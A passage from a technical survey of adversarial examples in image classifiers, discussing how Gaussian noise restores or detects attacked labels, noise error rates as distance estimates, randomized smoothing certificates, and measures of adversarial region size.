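On MNIST, the limits on pixel values offer a partial explanation of why noise restores the correct label. Around a black pixel with value 0, Cao's random values run from 0 to 0.3 and average 0.15. If an attack has raised that pixel to 0.1, they run from 0 to 0.4 and average 0.2, so the attack's change of 0.1 shrinks to an average difference of 0.05. The same happens at white pixels, and nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black or white. On average, the noisy copies of an adversarial digit therefore differ from those of the original by only about half the attack's distortion. Since the attack stopped just past the boundary, halving the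 distortion could easily put most copies back on the correct side, even if the boundary is flat.

CIFAR-10 photographs have fewer pixels at the limits, and 0.02 is a small change, so this effect should be weak there. The recovery on CIFAR-10 is therefore better evidence that the correct class bends around adversarial images. If an image lies inside a right-angled corner, at distance m from both walls, and the correct class fills everything outside, most noisy copies get the correct label once σ exceeds about 1.8m. Cao's noise would restore the label of any such image less than 0.006 from the walls, a plausible depth for attacks that stop at the boundary.

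The corner also shows why recovery works only within a range of noise. The noise has to be strong compared with the depth of the adversarial image, but weak enough that natural images keep their labels. On MNIST, accuracy on natural images began to fall once r passed about 0.3. Deeper adversarial images require stronger noise, so beyond some depth no noise scale works.

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also tries to "combat noise with noise", but it combines the network's internal representations instead of taking a vote on labels. Stochastic resonance is an effect in which added noise makes a weak signal easier to detect. The method needs no training, and it recovered up to 68.1% of the image classification accuracy lost to an attack.

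### Medical images with two classes

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, tested noise on chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, photographs of healthy and diseased retinas, and brain scans with and without tumours. For each set of images, they adapted three networks pre-trained on ImageNet, and the adapted networks reached accuracies between 89% and 99%. Each network returns one number between 0 (healthy) and 1 (diseased). Because there are only two labels, an image that loses its wrong label regains the correct one.

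They attacked the correctly classified test images with FGSM, the basic iterative method, PGD and DeepFool. The iterative attacks stopped as soon as the label changed, and only successful attacks were kept. Then they added Gaussian noise, with standard deviations from 0.01 to 0.05, and measured how far the network's output moved. They repeated this eight times per image and took the median. They classified an image as attacked if its output moved by more than two standard deviations of the movement on natural images.

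A noise scale of 0.03 worked best overall. The best value for each combination of network and dataset ranged from 0.02 to 0.05, except for DeepFool images, where 0.01 was enough. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska attribute this to DeepFool's smaller distortions. With the best noise scale for each case, the method detected 94.8% of attacked images on average and wrongly flagged 3.0% of natural ones. The detection rate ranged from 81.7%, for FGSM on retinal images with ResNet50V2, to 99.8%, for DeepFool on brain scans with the same network.

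These are detection rates, and the share of labels restored may be lower, because an output can move a long way towards the correct class without reaching it. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska write that the noisy image almost always gets the original's label, but they give no table of accuracy after noise.

The rates also depend on which images are included. On chest X-rays with the ResNet-based network, detection averaged 86.1% over all 624 test images, including those on which the attack had failed. Among the 429 images that the network had originally classified with high confidence, the detection rate was 98.0%, with 1.8% false alarms.

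Their explanation for the recovery is doubtful. They used standard measures of image similarity to compare an FGSM distortion of 0.01 with and without noise of 0.03, and found that the noise changed the distortion beyond recognition while hardly altering the scan. They infer that noise mainly disrupts the distortion. But adding noise leaves the whole distortion in the image, and the similarity scores show only that the noise is larger than the distortion. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every value by 0.01 moves the image a distance of 3.9 in pixel space, and noise of 0.03 typically moves it only 0.03 along that direction.

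A curved response by the network explains the results better. If its output changed linearly near the attacked image, the eight noisy copies would move towards the correct class about as often as away from it, and the median would stay close to zero. Roth and colleagues measured the same kind of steady shift towards the correct class. With two classes, a moderate shift can be enough to change the label, because the image can't be assigned to a third class instead. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska leave open, for future work, whether noise reliably restores labels with more classes.

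### Searching for the way back

A defender with access to the network can use a directed search instead of random noise. In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) in effect attack the adversarial image a second time. They follow the gradient in the direction that lowers the network's confidence in the current label, stop when the label changes, and take the new label as the correct one.

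The idea relies on the attack having stopped near the boundary it crossed, because the nearest other class is then probably the original one. Morimoto and colleagues tested this with seven untargeted attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 1,000 successful adversarial images for each combination. The search found the correct label for at least 91% of the images in every combination, and for more than 99% in most.

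On CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner distortions had an average length of 0.157, but the distance back to the correct label was only 0.0003 to 0.0028, depending on the search method. The LocalSearch attack, which changes a few pixels strongly, produced distortions of length 5.8, yet its images were only 0.02 to 0.04 from a change of label. A long distortion can therefore still leave an image close to the edge of an adversarial region.

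The search could restore the correct label without retracing the attack. For Carlini–Wagner images on CIFAR-10, a search based on DeepFool moved almost exactly opposite to the original distortion, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the reversed direction. For LocalSearch images, the similarity was close to zero, so the search moved nearly at right angles to the distortion. It still restored 91% of the labels, so the correct class was evidently close by in directions the attack had not used.

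In the same study, blacking out randomly selected pixels restored 12% to 25% of labels on CIFAR-10 and 26% to 32% on MNIST, while the directed search restored at least 99% for the same attacks. This is only a rough comparison of random and directed changes, because blacking out pixels is a harsher change than adding faint Gaussian noise.

The search can also end in a third class, which is neither the correct class nor the attack's target. Morimoto and colleagues ranked the wrong classes by their scores on the original image, then made attacks that targeted the runner-up and the classes below it. For ImageNet images made with the basic iterative method, the search restored at least 99.7% of the correct labels when the target was the runner-up and 85% to 89% when it was the fifth-ranked class. With FGSM, the rate fell from about 92% to about 15%, and the average distortion grew from 2.4 to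 23.6.

They give two possible reasons for these failures. The regions of the target class and the correct class may not touch, so the search has to enter some other class first. Or the regions may touch, but the gradient leads elsewhere. They illustrate both possibilities with two-dimensional maps of CIFAR-10 images, but such maps distort distances and can't establish which regions touch in pixel space.

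The search is also limited in practice because it always changes the label. It would replace a natural image's correct label with a wrong one, so it needs a separate detector to select which images to correct. Cao's vote doesn't need a detector because it leaves the labels of most natural images unchanged.

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, compared two defences against adversarial images for CLIP. CLIP is a network that converts images and captions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and labels an image with the class name whose caption fits it best. They attacked it with ten steps of PGD that could change each pixel value by at most 1/255. One defence added uniform random noise of up to 4/255. The other searched within the same 4/255 limit for the change that moves the image's embedding furthest from where it started. The search uses no labels,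 and it stops at once if the first random change already moves the embedding a long way.

| Defence | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 2.7% |
| Random noise | 61.6% | 3.9% |
| Directed search | 59.8% | 39.2% |

The figures are averages over 16 datasets. Noise restored almost none of the correct labels, although it was more than twice as long as the attack's distortion. Against a stronger attack of up to 4/255, accuracy was 0.09% without noise, 0.06% with noise and 20.6% with the search. However, the search lowered accuracy on natural ImageNet images from 59.7% to 49.4%.

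### How depth changes the answer

The CLIP results seem to contradict the view that adversarial images are fragile. Xing and colleagues measured how far noise moved an image's embedding, relative to the embedding's length. The embeddings of attacked images moved less than those of natural images under noise of up to 4/255, and moved more only under stronger noise. The researchers call such attacked images "falsely stable".

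A likely reason is that the images lie far past the decision boundary. PGD keeps going after it crosses the boundary, and CLIP is so easy to fool that a budget of 1/255 probably carries most images well beyond it. Roth and colleagues used PGD with a budget of 8/255, or 0.031, and noise alone seldom restored the label. Cao's iterative attack on CIFAR-10 used an average of 0.008, and the vote removed the target label from 71% of its images. The images that had moved further kept their wrong labels more often, though the comparison is loose because the networks differed.

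Cao's data allow a more controlled comparison, because the network and the type of attack stayed the same while the Carlini–Wagner images were made progressively deeper. Hardly any of the shallowest images kept their target label in the vote, but all the images did once the distortions were about 70% longer on MNIST, or twice as long on CIFAR-10. Some of the digits had by then changed so much that people could hardly recognise them, so a few of these "wrong" labels were arguably fair.

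Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, based a detector on the effect of depth. The detector applies two tests and rejects an image that fails either one. The noise test adds Gaussian noise to the image, which fails if the absolute changes in all the class probabilities add up to too much. The proximity test runs a gradient attack on the image, which fails if the label takes too many steps to change.

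Natural images usually pass both tests. They are stable under random noise, yet a gradient attack moves them into another class within a few steps. Yu and colleagues describe this combination as almost paradoxical, but the half-space model largely explains it. If the nearby boundary is flat, even noise at the scale of 0.1 that they used on ImageNet would seldom push an image across it.

Ordinary adversarial images fail the noise test, which separated them cleanly from natural images on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The proximity test could not separate them, because both kinds needed similarly few steps to reach another class.

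Roth and colleagues measured these distances on CIFAR-10. They used DeepFool, with an added search that lands precisely on the boundary, to find the nearest other class. The average distance was 0.37 for adversarial images and 0.27 for natural ones. If the boundary were flat, adversarial images would be slightly more stable than natural ones, so distance alone cannot explain why noise disturbs them more. DeepFool can miss a shorter route, but a second measurement also suggests that adversarial images lie farther from the boundary. The label changed, on average, 43% of the way along the straight line from a natural image to its adversarial version. The part on the adversarial side was therefore 1.33 times as long as the part on the natural side, close to the ratio of 1.37 between the two DeepFool distances.

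Being close to a boundary makes it easier for noise to change an adversarial image's predicted label, but natural images can be just as close and keep theirs. Cao's account is therefore incomplete. The difference must come from the shape of the boundary or from how the scores change around the image.

Yu and colleagues found that adversarial images placed deeper in the wrong region, unlike ordinary ones, pass the noise test, in some cases more easily than natural images do. But they need unusually many gradient steps to reach another class. On ImageNet, the middle 40% of their step counts hardly overlapped with the middle 40% for natural images. The proximity test, which counts these steps, therefore catches many of the images that the noise test misses.

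Attackers who anticipate a noise test can weaken it. Against such an attack on WideResNet, the detection rate of Roth and colleagues' test fell from 99.1% to 71.4%, with 4.5% false alarms. Yu and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows both of their tests. In the worst of six attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-101, their detector caught 49% of adversarial images at a false-alarm rate of 20%, compared with the 20% that rejecting images at random would have caught. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the lowest detection rate was 26%.

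The results of the separate tests show the trade-off between stability and closeness. For one attack, the noise test alone detected 58.5% of the images, and the proximity test, run towards a chosen class, detected 20.5%. For another, the noise test detected only 6.6% and the proximity test 72.4%. These attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.1, which is often visible. When the attacker did not know about the detector and could change values by only 0.03, the detector caught at least 97.6% of the images with a 5% false alarm rate.

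On CIFAR-10, the detector's lowest detection rate against an informed attacker was 37%, at a false alarm rate of 20%. The detector depends on natural images being both stable under noise and close to another class, and Yu and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images lack this combination. Their network tolerated noise of only 0.01, a tenth of the ImageNet value, and they argue that natural images with fewer dimensions lie relatively further from the boundary. They recommend the detector only for natural images that have both properties.

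## Noise errors and adversarial regions around correctly classified images

Researchers can also add random noise to the original, correctly classified image. Szegedy and colleagues did this in 2013 and took the low error rates as a sign that adversarial images are rare and hard to find. Ford and colleagues instead argued that the few noisy images that are misclassified lie in the same regions that attacks reach, so the share of noisy copies that a classifier mislabels roughly predicts how close the nearest adversarial image is.

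### From an error rate to a distance

The set of all wrongly labelled points is the error set, and the noise error rate μ of an original image is the probability that a probe around it lands in that set. If the error set near the image is a half-space, its nearest point lies at a distance of

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

This is the half-space formula solved for the original image's depth. The table applies it to a range of error rates.

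| Noise error rate at σ = 0.1 | Predicted distance to the nearest error | Probes needed for a 95% chance of seeing an error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 29 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.37 | about 30,000 |
| one in a million | 0.48 | about 3 million |

Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only about doubles the distance to the nearest error. Ford and colleagues calculate that on ImageNet, even with σ = 0.6, the error rate must be below 10⁻¹⁵ before the nearest error is more than 5.0 away (the formula gives about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷). They also searched for the changes of a given length that most reduce a standard measure of visual similarity, and found that changes shorter than 5 were still almost imperceptible. A classifier with flat boundaries that resisted every imperceptible change would therefore make practically no errors in heavy noise, and sampling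 could not confirm an error rate that low.

For the same reason, finding no errors under noise is only weak evidence that there is no adversarial image nearby. Sutton and colleagues used 2,000 probes per image. Even if none of them changes the label, the error rate could still be 0.15%. In the half-space model, that rate would put the nearest adversarial image only 3σ away.

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) anticipated this argument using an artificial dataset of high-dimensional spheres. It proved a bound, which holds for any classifier, relating the average distance to the nearest error to the error rate on the data. There is no such theorem for photographs because nobody can write down their distribution. The noise error rate is useful because Gaussian noise around a photograph has a known distribution.

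### Predicted and measured distances

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They found the σ at which 1% of an image's probes are errors and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. If the boundary were flat, that error would be 2.33σ away. The errors were at about the distances expected for a linear classifier with the same noise error rate.

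The distance predicted from noise can be close to the distance PGD finds. For one CIFAR-10 image, the network mislabelled about 1.7% of probes at σ = 0.05, which predicts an error at a distance of 0.106. PGD found one at 0.12. The network gave the correct class a probability of 99.9995% on the original image, and gave the wrong class 61.4% at the PGD error. Moving another 0.07 in the same direction raised the wrong class's probability to 99%, so the attack had stopped just inside a region that continues for some distance. The true nearest error may be closer than 0.12, since PGD can miss it.

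For another CIFAR-10 slice, Ford and colleagues report a noise error rate of 0.21% and a distance of 0.081, but at σ = 0.04 the formula gives a distance of about 0.115 for that error rate. A misplaced decimal point would explain the mismatch, because an error rate of 2.1% gives 0.081. The argument does not depend on this example.

Saving noisy images as compressed files before classifying them can also distort a noise error rate. Ford and colleagues tested an Inception v3 network that had trained on noisy images against the heaviest Gaussian noise in a standard ImageNet benchmark. It was 57% accurate when they added the noise in memory, but only 10% accurate on the benchmark's published files, which contain the same kind of noise but are compressed as JPEGs. The compression artefacts are hard to see.

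### Slices through the error set

Ford and colleagues coloured two-dimensional slices of pixel space by label to see whether noise and attacks find the same errors. In the main comparison, each slice passed through the original image, an error from PGD and an error from random noise. In their main examples, both errors lay in the same connected region of misclassified images.

This is strong evidence for that pair of errors, because points connected by a path in the slice are also connected in the full pixel space. A region that looks broken in a slice may still be connected outside it. It is less clear how typical the pairs are. Ford and colleagues also show a slice in which the PGD error and the noise error have different wrong labels, and they say that not all slices look like the main one.

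A flat boundary near the original can also explain some other slices in which the boundary looks far away. One slice contains the CIFAR-10 original and two random errors. Both errors lie very close to the decision boundary, but the boundary does not appear to come near the original. The half-space model predicts both observations. With the boundary at 0.106 from the original, noise errors lie about 2.8 from the original but on average less than 0.02 past the boundary. Each random error is displaced almost parallel to the boundary, so a slice through the original and two errors meets the boundary at a very shallow angle. In that slice, the boundary appears about 1.7 from the original, sixteen times its real distance.

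Averaging many noise errors cancels most of the noise that differs between them and leaves the direction they share. The average of many errors around this image was also an error, with a probability of 55.3% for the wrong class, at a distance of only 0.33 from the original. A flat boundary explains that distance if the average covers roughly 80 errors, in which case most of the 0.33 is leftover noise and about 0.12 is movement towards the boundary. If the errors had come from many unrelated pockets in different directions, their average would probably have been classified correctly.

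Another slice covers much longer distances. It contains an ordinary test image that the network wrongly labels an elephant and an adversarial image with the same wrong label. Ford and colleagues had made the adversarial image to be far from the original in Euclidean distance while still looking like it. It was farther from the original than the misclassified test image was, but both lay in the same connected region. A misclassified region can therefore extend as far as the distance between unrelated photographs.

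### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

The prediction for the original image depends on the boundary being flat. Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that holds for error sets of any shape.

In its oldest form, the isoperimetric inequality states that of all flat shapes with a given area, the disc has the shortest perimeter. The Gaussian version replaces area with the probability that noise lands in a set, and perimeter with how fast that probability grows when the set expands by a distance ε in all directions. The slowest-growing sets are half-spaces. For noise with σ = 1 and an error set of probability μ, the chance that a noisy copy lies within ε of an error is therefore at least

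Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε).

This reaches one half when ε = −Φ⁻¹(μ). Rescaling to other values of σ shows that at least half of all noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. With a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, whatever the shape of the classifier's decision boundaries.

The bound is the same expression as before, but it applies to the noisy copies, and the original may be much farther from an error. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier correctly labels every point within a distance of 5 from some image. Nearly all noisy copies at σ = 0.1 land between 5.3 and 5.8 from the image, so the classifier can still mislabel 1% of them. If it does, half of the noisy copies have an error within 0.23 by the theorem, even though the original has none within 5.

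For the original image, the shape of the error set determines whether the nearest error is closer or farther than predicted. If the error set is convex, like a wedge or a ball, it lies entirely behind a flat plane through its nearest point. It therefore contains no more of the noise than a half-space at that distance, so the nearest error is at or inside the predicted distance. If the region of correct answers is convex instead, the same reasoning puts the nearest error at or beyond the predicted distance. The formula is exact only when the boundary is flat, which is the case between these two.

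The theorem also limits how far a defence can move errors from noisy images without reducing the noise error rate. If a typical noisy copy at σ = 0.1 is at least 0.5 from any error, the noise error rate can be at most about 3 in 10 million. Ford and colleagues plotted the distances from noisy copies to the errors that PGD found for an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one and one trained on noise, along with the maximum distance the theorem allows. Moving the errors farther from noisy images also made the classifiers more accurate on those images, as the theorem requires.

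### What training changes

Adversarial training trains a network on adversarial images, made afresh during training and paired with their correct labels. If attacks and noise reach the same errors, this should also help against noise, and training on noise should help against attacks. Ford and colleagues tested this on a benchmark that corrupts CIFAR-10 test images in various ways at five levels of severity. For the adversarially trained network, they used the one that Mądry and colleagues had released. The accuracies below are averages over the five levels.

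| Training | Speckle noise | Shot noise | Impulse noise | Changed contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.8% | 59.3% | 53.3% | 92.2% |
| Adversarial | 81.8% | 82.8% | 68.8% | 77.0% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | 91.1% | 91.8% | 81.5% | 58.9% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.4 | 84.6% | 84.6% | 84.5% | 41.5% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy under all three kinds of random pixel noise, although the network had never trained on them. Training on noise also improved resistance to small adversarial changes, but only moderately. This is consistent with how slowly the distance to the boundary grows as error rates fall. Cutting errors at σ = 0.1 from 10% to 1% adds only about a tenth of a unit. The small gain also makes the result easier to reconcile with Sutton and colleagues, who concluded that training on noise hardly reduces vulnerability. They measured whether an attack succeeds at all,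 and most images remain open to attack when the boundary moves so little.

The connection does not extend to every kind of image corruption. Both kinds of training made the network worse at handling changes in contrast and fog. Robustness to random pixel noise is related to robustness to small Euclidean distortions because Gaussian noise, unlike fog, spreads equally in all directions.

Networks trained on noisy images still misclassify some noisy images. At σ = 0.15, a CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but 77.5% on noisy test images. At σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had a noise error rate of at least 0.1%, so the nearest error to each of these images is predicted to lie within a distance of 0.31. The errors are spread over many images, so removing a few especially difficult ones would not eliminate them.

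Ford and colleagues propose noise as a quick check on new defences. They tested published ImageNet defences that used operations such as JPEG compression, random resizing and reducing the number of brightness levels. Other researchers had already shown that these methods only made errors harder for standard attacks to find. None of the methods improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so testing them with noise would have revealed their weakness early.

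However, a defence that works can also fail the check. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel value, which made it much harder to attack with small changes but less accurate on noisy images.

| MNIST test | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
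| A fifth of pixels affected by pepper noise | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Gaussian noise along 100 main directions of variation | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Random warping | 89.5% | 93.2% |

The likely reason is that the network learned to threshold its input, in effect turning every pixel fully black or fully white. If the threshold is 0.5, a change of 0.3 cannot push a black or white pixel across it, so thresholding removes a small adversarial distortion. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 pushes about 5% of the pixels across, or some 37 per digit, and thresholding then flips each of them from black to white or white to black. Ford and colleagues accept that this model violates their assumption of linearity.

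With a flat boundary, an image could hardly withstand changes of 0.3 in every pixel value and still be mislabelled often under random noise. If the boundary's direction is spread evenly over k pixels, the image must be at least 0.3√k away to withstand those changes. For only ten pixels that distance is 0.95, and noise at σ = 0.3 would cause errors less than once in a thousand probes. By comparison, the adversarially trained network mislabelled more than a fifth of its noisy digits.

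### Whether small pockets are needed

Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial images are about as close to correctly classified images as we should expect, given how often networks misclassify images with random noise added. Small, strangely shaped pockets of error are not needed to explain the distances. However, the argument does not explain why networks make noise errors in the first place, and it cannot rule out pockets too small for random noise to hit.

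If such a tiny pocket lay beside the original image, though, an attack would find an error much closer than the formula predicts, because the pocket would add almost nothing to the noise error rate. In the detailed CIFAR-10 example, the attack's error was slightly farther away than predicted. If PGD had reached the tip of a right-angled corner at distance 0.12, about 0.2% of the noisy images would have fallen in that corner. A flat boundary at the same distance would have given 0.8%, and the measured error rate was 1.7%. Other misclassified regions may account for some of the errors, but nothing about this image suggests a narrow region.

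Most of the known exceptions count against flat boundaries, but they do not support the pocket theory either. The thresholding MNIST network makes more noise errors than a flat boundary would predict from how hard it is to attack. So does the network in the cat example of Sutton and colleagues, where the attack needed a distortion about three times as long as the noise errors implied. A hidden pocket would have the opposite effect, producing too few noise errors for how easy the network is to attack.

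Probes around adversarial images suggest narrower regions. Bell and colleagues found that persistence drops at the boundary as it would at a corner, and Roth and colleagues saw the correct class close in from the sides. A wrong region may well have a blunt corner near the original image and widen from there. It would then be large and connected to the errors found with random noise, but would still occupy a minority of the directions around an adversarial image at its edge. Ford and colleagues' claim therefore holds up better for size and distance than for flatness.

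### Turning noise votes into a guarantee

If many noise errors suggest a nearby adversarial image, few noise errors should offer some protection. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that they do if the classifier outputs the class it predicts most often across noisy copies of the image.

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier g from any base classifier f. To label an image x, g adds Gaussian noise of scale σ and returns the label that f would give most often. Suppose the top label wins a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up a share p_B. Then g gives the same label to every image within a Euclidean distance of

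R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

In practice, Cohen and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the runner-up class gets all the remaining votes. This simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9, R is about 0.32. If the other 10% splits evenly between two classes, the full formula gives about 0.37.

The proof rests on the base classifier that would lose votes fastest. Of all the regions that hold 90% of the noise around x, the one that keeps the least when the centre of the noise moves by a distortion δ is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. In that worst case, the share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, it falls from 90% to 74% at a distance of 0.16 and reaches 50% at 0.32. Any other base classifier keeps at least as many votes. No larger radius can be guaranteed from the shares alone, because f might be exactly this half-space.

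When the top label is correct, 1 − p_A is the noise error rate μ, so σΦ⁻¹(p_A) equals −σΦ⁻¹(μ). Ford and colleagues use this number to estimate the distance to the base classifier's nearest error, assuming a flat boundary. In Cohen and colleagues' analysis, a flat boundary is the worst case, so the same number is a guaranteed radius for a boundary of any shape. The guarantee covers only the vote, and the base classifier may still have adversarial images well inside the radius.

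If an original image keeps its correct label in 90% of probes at σ = 0.25, and an attacker finds an adversarial image for the base classifier 0.2 away, then a vote around the adversarial image must return the correct label, whatever the attack. The adversarial region can still exist there, but it must fill less than half of the surrounding noise. When a vote fails to restore the label, as it did for many of the deeper images in Cao's experiments, the distortion is larger than the radius that the vote around the original image could certify at that noise scale.

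Nobody can compute each label's share exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to pick the top label and 100,000 new ones to find a lower limit for its share. The chance that the resulting radius is wrong is at most 0.1%. If the lower limit is not above one half, the procedure abstains. When all the copies agree, the largest radius it can certify is about 3.8σ with 100,000 copies and 3.2σ with 10,000.

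The base classifier also has to work on very noisy images, which look very different from ordinary training photographs, so Cohen and colleagues added noise to its training images. On ImageNet, certifying one image took 110 seconds, while a vote without a certificate took 0.15 seconds and needed only 100 noisy copies.

### Guarantees in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy at a radius is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly, with a guarantee that the label stays the same out to at least that radius. Later work raised it mainly by denoising the probes before classifying them. A diffusion model, a network trained to generate images by removing noise, removes most of the noise, and a strong ordinary classifier labels the result. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier.

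Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues noticed in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) that the denoiser misestimates the noise and returns images unlike those the classifier was trained on. They therefore searched for noise that leads to images that are especially hard to classify, and trained the classifier on those images.

| Certified accuracy on ImageNet | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
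|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Earlier diffusion method with a fine-tuned classifier | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 images, so each of their figures has a standard error of 4 to 5 percentage points, and their lead over the earlier diffusion method is uncertain. The gain since 2019 is clear, though part of it comes from much larger networks. The certified radii are still small. A distortion of length 1, spread evenly over a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each value by less than one brightness level out of 255.

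The main practical difficulty is still the number of probes. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, put it at 10,000 to 100,000 passes through the network per image. Their alternative treats most of the network as linear around the image and approximates the distribution of class probabilities under noise. It then samples from this distribution, which takes far less computation than running the network. This reduced the computation by nearly a factor of ten on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and by up to a factor of 494 on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi.

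Lin and colleagues present the result as a formal guarantee and give theoretical arguments for it. Some caution seems justified because their confidence limit covers the sampling from the approximate distribution, while the linear approximation is meant for short noise vectors. At σ = 0.25, the noise vector for an ImageNet photograph has a length of about 97.

Other methods avoid the vote. If a network's score can change by at most K per unit of distance, a two-class label with score f(x) cannot change within a distance of |f(x)|/K. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built networks from operations that keep K at 1 and scaled them to two billion parameters. Their guarantee is certain and needs no noisy copies, whereas smoothing leaves a small chance of error. On ImageNet, the largest network had a certified accuracy of 22.4% at radius 1, up from 14.2% for an earlier network of this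 type, but its ordinary accuracy was only 41.0%. Smoothing with a denoiser certifies far more images at the same radius.

*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) derives robustness guarantees from the arrangement of the data. A pre-trained network converts images into a representation in which each class roughly forms an ellipsoidal cloud, and the classifier picks the best-fitting cloud. A closed formula gives the safe distance in this representation, and a limit on how fast the representation changes with the image converts it to a distance in pixel space. The certified accuracy degrades gradually as the clouds depart from the ideal shape. The paper reports results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that match or beat other methods and require little computation.

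Discarding some of the noisy copies, such as those on which the classifier is unsure, can invalidate the smoothing guarantee. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that the usual formula can then certify a ball that contains a decision boundary. For example, if a system drops nine out of ten copies and the classifier gives 90% of the rest the same label, that label accounts for only 9% of all the copies.

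Their simplest example has one dimension, two labels and σ = 1, and it keeps only the probes that land below −1 or above 1. From a starting point of −0.1, the left-hand label gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the majority label changes at zero, which is 0.1 away. If the discarded probes are included in the total, the two labels have shares of 18.4% and 13.6%, and the radius is exactly 0.1.

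The usual formula still holds if the retained probes form a convex set, or if a fixed operation changes the probes without dropping any. Clamping pixel values to the permitted range is such an operation, so it does not invalidate a smoothing guarantee, even though it distorts the half-space model's predictions.

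## Measuring the size and shape of adversarial regions

Noise probes measure an adversarial region by how much random noise can be added to an image inside it before the image leaves the region. Other methods measure other properties, so a region can be large in one sense and small in another. "Large" can mean that the region fills a sizeable share of a ball around the original image, that many mutually perpendicular directions lead into it, or that it is thick, with its boundaries far apart.

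### Nearby regions with almost no volume

Suppose a flat decision boundary lies at distance d from an original image, and draw a ball of radius r around the image. The boundary slices a cap off the ball, and every point in the cap gets a wrong label. The cap's share of the ball's volume is

½ · I_{1−d²/r²}((n + 1)/2, ½),

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function, a standard function that runs from 0 to 1. Once d is several times r/√n, the share is close to

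(1 − d²/r²)^((n+1)/2) / (√(2πn) · d/r).

For CIFAR-10, n = 3,072. If the ball has radius 0.5 and the boundary is 0.1 from the image, d/r is 0.2 and the number in brackets is 0.96. Raising that to the power 1,536.5 gives 6 × 10⁻²⁸, and dividing by 27.8 gives 2 × 10⁻²⁹. Random points from the ball would practically never land in the cap, even though an attacker needs to move only a fifth of the way to the edge of the ball to reach it.

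The number of dimensions causes this. With the same two distances, the cap fills 35% of a three-dimensional ball, about 8 × 10⁻⁹ of a ball in MNIST's 784 dimensions, and about 10⁻¹³⁰¹ of one in the space of OverFeat's inputs. The same region extends beyond the ball and fills half of pixel space, so a region can be large even if it fills only a tiny share of the ball.

### Adversarial sparsity

Plain sampling cannot measure such shares, so Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, restrict an attack and record how loose the restriction must be for the attack to succeed. They call this measure adversarial sparsity.

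For Euclidean distortions of length ε, the measurement starts with a random direction u and limits the attack to distortions within an angle α of u. A binary search finds the smallest α at which a version of PGD confined to that cone still changes the label. The image's sparsity is the average of this smallest angle, in radians, over 100 random directions. Higher sparsity means that wrong answers are harder to find from a typical direction. With 10 search steps and 20 PGD steps per attack, one image takes 20,000 gradient computations, or a few seconds on a graphics card.

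For distortions with a limited maximum norm, the measurement starts with a random pattern that moves every pixel value up or down by ε. The attack may then change the first m values in a random order. Sparsity is the average m the attack needs to succeed.

Olivier and Raj leave out images that have no adversarial image within the budget. The table gives averages over 1,000 vulnerable CIFAR-10 test images, with a Euclidean budget of 0.5 and a maximum-norm budget of 8/255.

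| Network | Accuracy under Euclidean attack | Sparsity (radians) | Accuracy under maximum-norm attack | Sparsity (values out of 3,072) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 0% | 0.180 | 0% | 57 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 67.3% | 0.553 | 47.2% | 277 |
| WideResNet-70-16, adversarial training with extra data | 82.3% | 0.581 | 62.9% | 213 |

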